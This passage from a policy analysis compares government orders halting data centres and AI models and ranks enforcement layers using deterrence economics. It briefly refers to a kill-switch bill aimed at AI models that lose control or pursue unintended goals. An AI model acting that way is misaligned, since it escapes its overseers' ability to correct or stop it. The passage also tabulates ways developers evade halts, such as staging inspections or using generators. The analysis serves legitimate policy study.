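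The June case also gives critics good reason to fear abuse. CEPA, a think tank, notes that the government reviewed Fable 5 before its release, then disabled it within a day of a corporate complaint, while already in litigation with the model's maker. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. In Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, a supporter of AI oversight calls export control the "least answerable instrument" available to the administration. This doesn't prove that officials invented the security concern, but they gave outsiders no way to check it.

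Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a fair and transparent process. Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards. The kill-switch bill partly meets these aims by requiring a report to Congress after each order and allowing an appeal to a federal court. But a developer's request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and the bill's definition of losing control could cover a model that pursues almost any unintended goal. An administration could therefore use an ordinary malfunction as an excuse to issue an order. Narrower triggers would reduce that danger, but officials would have to wait longer to act when a model really is out of control.

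## The layers of enforcement compared

Anthropic switched off its models within hours of the June order, while China's freeze on golf courses took about ten years to slow construction. The table compares these and the other halts. "None reported" means only that no defiance has become public.

| Case | Issuing body | Addressee | Legal power | Layers used | How resistance was found | Time until work stopped | What continued |
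|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sichuan mining cut-off, 2021 | Provincial planning and energy authorities | Power suppliers | Administrative order | Electricity | Power-use records | About 2 days | Some off-grid mining |
| China's national mining ban, 2021 | NDRC and ten other bodies | Local governments, power companies, banks, miners | Notice ranking below a law | Electricity, loans, inspection, personal liability | Mining-pool data, machine sales, public tips | Never fully | About 14–20% of world hashrate in 2025 |
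| Kosovo mining ban, 2022 | National government | Miners | Government ban | Inspection and seizure | Police raids | Weeks, for seized machines | Probably mining with new machines |
| Chinese data-centre curbs, from 2024 | NDRC and three other bodies | Cities | Published action plan | Permits, inspection | No defiance proven | Not known | Building in the hubs and some counties |
| Chinese chip guidance, 2025 | Unnamed regulators | State-funded data centres | Window guidance | Chips | None reported | Not known | Sites over 30% complete, pending review |
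| Chinese coal halts, 2016–17 | Central planners and energy regulator | Provinces, named plants | Administrative orders | Permits, electricity | Satellite images | Varied; about 60% of capacity had stopped advancing by July 2018 | 107 GW of construction |
| Chinese golf freeze, 2004 | Central government | Local governments, developers | Administrative ban | Permits, inspection, personal liability | Campaign inspections | About 10 years | 496 courses |
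| Dutch hyperscale freeze, 2022 | Housing minister | Municipalities | Planning law | Permits | None reported | Same day, for new applications | Sites with permits; two exempt municipalities |
| Thai pause, 2026 | Data-centre committee | Developers of 49 projects; permitting agencies | None over the 49; permit powers over 117 others | Permits | No published checks | Not known for the 49 | Possibly any of the 49 |
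| Google in Wallonia, 2026 | Regional planning authorities | Workers, Google | Planning law | Permits, inspection | Greenpeace's images | About 3 months after the permit fell; same day once inspectors came | Safety work |
| Google in Finland, 2026 | Licensing and Supervision Agency | Google's subsidiary | Environmental assessment rules | Order backed by a possible fine | A journalist's visit | 17 days allowed; not confirmed | Planning and surveys |
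| US offshore wind orders, 2025 | Interior Department | Developers | Federal leases | Permits | None reported; developers sued | Almost at once, for 21 to 42 days | Safety work |
| New York and Oregon pauses, 2026 | Governors | State regulators | Control of environmental permits | Permits | None reported | At once, for pending permits | Sites with all their permits |
| Texas pauses, 2026 | Governor | Grid and environmental regulators | Governor's letters | Electricity, permits | Campaigners read state records | Some approvals ran on into October | Sites already approved |
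| Soviet pipeline ban, 1982 | US president | Foreign subsidiaries and licensees | Export law | Supply of American goods | Open deliveries | Never, at Dresser France | Compressor deliveries |
| MineOne order, 2024 | US president | Named companies at several levels | Foreign-investment law | Forced sale, inspection | A public tip | 90 days allowed; not confirmed | Probably mining under a new owner |
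| Remote-access chip rule, 2026 | BIS | Chip suppliers, data-centre operators | Export law | Chips, loans | Too early to say | Some loans froze before it took effect; 90 days allowed for existing services | Chips already installed |
| Anthropic directive, 2026 | Commerce Department | Anthropic | Export-licence letter | The developer's own controls | None reported | Within hours | Training and other models |

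Most of the orders that worked within days went to companies that could stop the activity themselves and had a lot to lose by refusing. State Grid answers to the central government, and the wind developers needed their leases. The slow orders went through local governments that wanted the projects.

Campaigners, a journalist or members of the public exposed the problem in Wallonia, Finland, Texas and Cheyenne. That should worry a ministry, because the table leaves out any developer who ignored a halt without anyone noticing, so its cases probably overstate how often defiance comes to light.

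### Ranking the layers

The ranking below is for Fallow Lane as it stood at the start, when it was half-built, had all its permits and was popular with the city. It is a judgment based on a small and uneven set of cases, and the layers in the middle of the ranking are close.

| Rank | Layer | Speed | Reversibility | Reliance on local cooperation | Main way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Electricity | Days for a running site; hurts a builder only at opening | Easy | High if the city owns the utility | On-site generators |
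| 2 | Site inspection | Same day, once inspectors arrive | Easy | Low if inspectors come from outside | Stage the visit, then restart |
| 3 | Chips | At once for new deliveries; no effect on installed chips | Fair, though buyers may lose their place in the queue | Very low | Intermediaries and other suppliers |
| 4 | Permits | At once before work starts; slow afterwards | Slow, often through a court | High | Redesign, splitting or a different label |
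| 5 | Loans | Days | Poor, because lenders stay wary | Low | The parent's own cash |
| 6 | Personal liability | Often years | Very poor after a prison sentence | Low if prosecutors are national | Leave no written instructions |

Electricity comes first because a finished site without power earns nothing, and a utility can reconnect it quickly if the order turns out to be a mistake. Grid operators often have their own reasons to refuse connections. Denmark paused new connection requests from data centres when demand reached 60 GW, more than eight times the country's peak consumption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Finland orders Google to stop work on two AI data centers*. In Amsterdam, Techzine reported, 591 customers were waiting for new or larger connections, so many people there would welcome a refusal to connect a data centre. But operators lose this reason once they expand the grid,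 and a developer with gas turbines may not need a grid connection. A government that relies on electricity must therefore also control the permits and fuel for generators.

Inspection is the only layer that can stop builders the same day, and what inspectors find can be used in the other layers. It ranks below electricity because inspectors have to keep returning.

Withholding chips would rank higher if more governments could do it. Chips account for much of Fallow Lane's unspent $2 billion, and no mayor can supply them. However, most countries import their AI chips, so their governments could block deliveries at the border but could not stop a foreign supplier from sending the same chips to a sister company abroad.

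Permits would rank first if construction had not started. At Fallow Lane the developer already has them all, and revoking one invites a lawsuit or a claim for compensation. Permit officials also depend on what the developer tells them. TASS's *В Нидерландах обошли экологическое законодательство ради дата-центра Microsoft* reports that provincial politicians in Amsterdam complained they had heard the three towers would serve universities and public organisations, then learned Microsoft would be the sole tenant. This made no legal difference because the Dutch ban is based on land and power, but the change of tenant could have decided the case under a rule about who uses the computing.

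A bank's reluctance to lend mainly affects developers who need loans. It is not much of an obstacle to a company like Microsoft, which paid about €44 million for farmland at Middenmeer, north of Amsterdam, while telling reporters it had no concrete plans to build there (IO+, *Microsoft buys land in Middenmeer for a new data center*, 2026).

Personal liability ranks last because it rarely stops a particular site in time. Over several years it may do more than any other layer, since it changes what local officials want, as the golf crackdown suggests. The cases provide almost no evidence about executives, since no court is publicly known to have jailed one for defying any of the halts in the table.

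### When defiance pays

All the figures in this example are invented. Ignoring a halt order lets Fallow Lane's developer open the site four months earlier, which is worth $100 million. The developer has a 50% chance of having to pay a $20 million fine. The expected fine, meaning the average over many such gambles, is therefore $10 million, so the developer gains $90 million on average by defying the order. A fine alone would have to reach $200 million to cancel out the benefit of opening early.

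Suppose there is a probability q that the utility refuses to connect the site for long enough to eliminate the four-month lead. The expected gain from finishing early then falls to (1 − q) × $100 million, while the expected fine remains $10 million. Defiance becomes unprofitable when q exceeds 90%. Few utilities would refuse that reliably, and one owned by a city that wants the site certainly would not.

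That threshold depends heavily on how long the refusal lasts. Suppose it also keeps the finished site dark for four months after an obedient developer would have opened, which costs another $100 million. The average result of defiance is then

(1 − q) × 100 − q × 100 − 10 = 90 − 200q

and this turns negative once q exceeds 45%. Doubling the fine to $40 million and leaving the refusal short would only lower the threshold from 90% to 80%. In this example, at least, a government gets far more from a longer refusal than from a bigger fine.

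*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974, a reprint of his 1968 article) takes an economic approach, assuming that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. For people indifferent to risk, raising the chance of punishment by a given percentage deters as much as raising its severity by the same percentage. People who avoid risk are deterred more by the increase in severity, while those who seek risk are deterred more by the increase in the chance of being punished.

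Catching offenders costs money, while a fine costs society almost nothing because somebody else receives it. Becker therefore concluded that, if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and impose very large fines on those few.

For a data centre, that policy has practical limits. A fine can't take more than the company has, so a parent can limit its losses by putting the project in a subsidiary with few other assets. Becker himself mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. Judges would probably be similarly reluctant to order the demolition of a nearly finished $3 billion building.

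Later research gives another reason to prefer a high chance of getting caught. Nagin's *Deterrence* highlights five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail strongly motivated people to pay overdue court fines. Much longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened 25 years or more for a third serious offence, was associated with about 20% fewer arrests among people who already had two, but probably cost far more than it was worth. Two studies of teenagers reaching the age at which they would be tried as adults found no convincing drop in crime.

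Nagin concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, partly because an arrest damages someone's reputation whatever the sentence. Durlauf and Nagin find very substantial evidence that certainty deters and little that severity does. Tyler (2024) ranks the speed of punishment between certainty and severity. Fines are particularly weak on speed, since anyone who owes one gains by delaying payment.

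These findings come from individuals, many with criminal records, and a company with a finance department may behave more like Becker's calculating offender. But people make a company's decisions, and an executive who would risk $20 million of the shareholders' money might still not risk a week in jail. If the findings apply to executives, personal liability is useful when it means a short jail sentence that a site director thinks is likely, and a law that threatens 20 years but is never enforced would do little.

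Nagin points out that even certain detection must lead to a consequence that hurts, though it need not be harsh. Weekly satellite images of Fallow Lane would change nothing if the developer knew that nobody would act on them.

### Independent layers

Two layers are independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. The short refusal would deter the developer only if it was more than 90% likely. Suppose the utility is only 70% likely to refuse power, and a chip exporter is independently 70% likely to withhold enough chips to wipe out the same four months. The chance that neither acts is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so the chance that at least one blocks the developer is 91%, which is just enough to deter it.

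If the mayor decides both the power connection and the building permit, Fallow Lane formally faces as many layers as before, but the mayor will either enforce both or enforce neither. Two layers that each have a 70% chance of being enforced therefore still give only a 70% chance overall. The developer expects to keep $30 million and pay $10 million in fines, for a net gain of $20 million.

The constraints on Microsoft's new land at Middenmeer come closer to being independent of each other. The municipality controls the zoning, which is still agricultural, and Dutchcowboys' *Eén Microsoft-datacenter verbruikt in zijn eentje 1 procent van alle stroom* (2026) reports that nobody has applied to change it. The grid is also full, so even if the council rezoned the land, Microsoft would still have to wait for power.

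Two layers of the same type can also be independent if different authorities control them. Provincie Noord-Holland's *Provincie verleent ontheffing voor datacenter in Aalsmeer* (2026) announced on 2 December that the province had granted an exemption for a data centre in Aalsmeer. The province could have stopped the project by refusing the exemption, and the municipality can still stop it by refusing the building permit.

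Courts are another check on a county that controls everything else. On 23 November a judge stopped work on a Google campus in Botetourt County, Virginia, according to UA.News' *Wallonia halts construction of Google data center in Belgium*. The county board had added an agreement with Google to its agenda during a meeting in June 2025 and approved it without discussion, which broke the state's law on public access to information. The judge cancelled what the county had done since and ordered a new hearing. This didn't require a national official, but somebody had to sue. The court was judging the county's procedure, so the county could approve the same campus again if it followed that procedure.

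Seemingly separate layers can also fail together because they rely on the same facts. If the business register lists a data centre as a warehouse, the planning office, the fire inspector and the bank may all miss it. Thailand's committee needed information from 16 government bodies to establish that 35 data centres were operating, according to TechRadar's *Thailand pauses all data center projects*. Combining those records helps, but if every agency then relies on the combined database, one false entry could mislead all of them.

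Layers of enforcement can also depend on the same decision. The Malaysian loans froze because of the American chip rule, so for those projects chips and loans were closer to one layer than two. If BIS grants a licence, the lenders lose their main reason to refuse. In Texas, the governor's letters paused both grid approvals and air permits.

### The case against stacking layers

Every added layer will also stop some lawful projects. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the layers work independently and each blocks 70% of defiant projects and 5% of lawful ones.

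| Layers | Defiant projects blocked | Lawful projects blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 5% |
| 2 | 91% | 10% |
| 3 | 97% | 14% |
| 5 | over 99% | 23% |

The second layer raises the chance of stopping a defiant developer by 21 percentage points and the chance of wrongly stopping a lawful one by about 5. The third raises these chances by about 6 and nearly 5 points. If lawful projects greatly outnumber defiant ones, as they usually should, the third layer stops more lawful projects than defiant ones. Two truly independent layers, with inspectors directing them where to act, look like a sensible default. A government could reasonably want more layers for a training run it considered catastrophic, since wrongly delaying a few data centres would do little harm by comparison.

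Mistakes are also harder to undo when several layers have acted on them. A utility can reconnect a site as soon as the ministry withdraws its order, but by then the lender may have lent its money elsewhere and the supplier may have sold the chips to another buyer, so a developer that wins in court could still lose the project.

Running the layers of enforcement costs money, and the smallest authorities are the least able to pay. After the forest clearing in Finland, Tapani Väistölä of the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation blamed an overheated market and partly the municipalities' lack of experience, according to UNN's *Google was ordered to halt the construction of data centers in Finland* (2026). If such a municipality had two more approvals to administer, it might simply grant both without proper scrutiny. The penalties also differ in cost. In Becker's terms, a fine transfers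 money from one party to another, while an idle data hall is a loss to its owner with no matching gain for anyone else.

Firms that obey an order to halt can end up worse off than firms that ignore it. In the example, a developer that stops gives up $100 million, and a rival that carries on may take its customers. If the government then raises electricity prices or tightens standards for the whole industry, the obedient developer bears those costs too. These losses give it less reason to obey the next order.

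A reward for stopping would help with that and also make defiance less attractive. Suppose the government gives developers that stop an earlier place in the queue for power, worth $40 million to Fallow Lane. Defiance must now earn more than $40 million to be worthwhile, so with the original fine and the short refusal, the threshold for q falls from 90% to 50%. Speculators might announce projects to collect the reward for stopping them, so the government should offer it only to developers that were visibly building when the order came.
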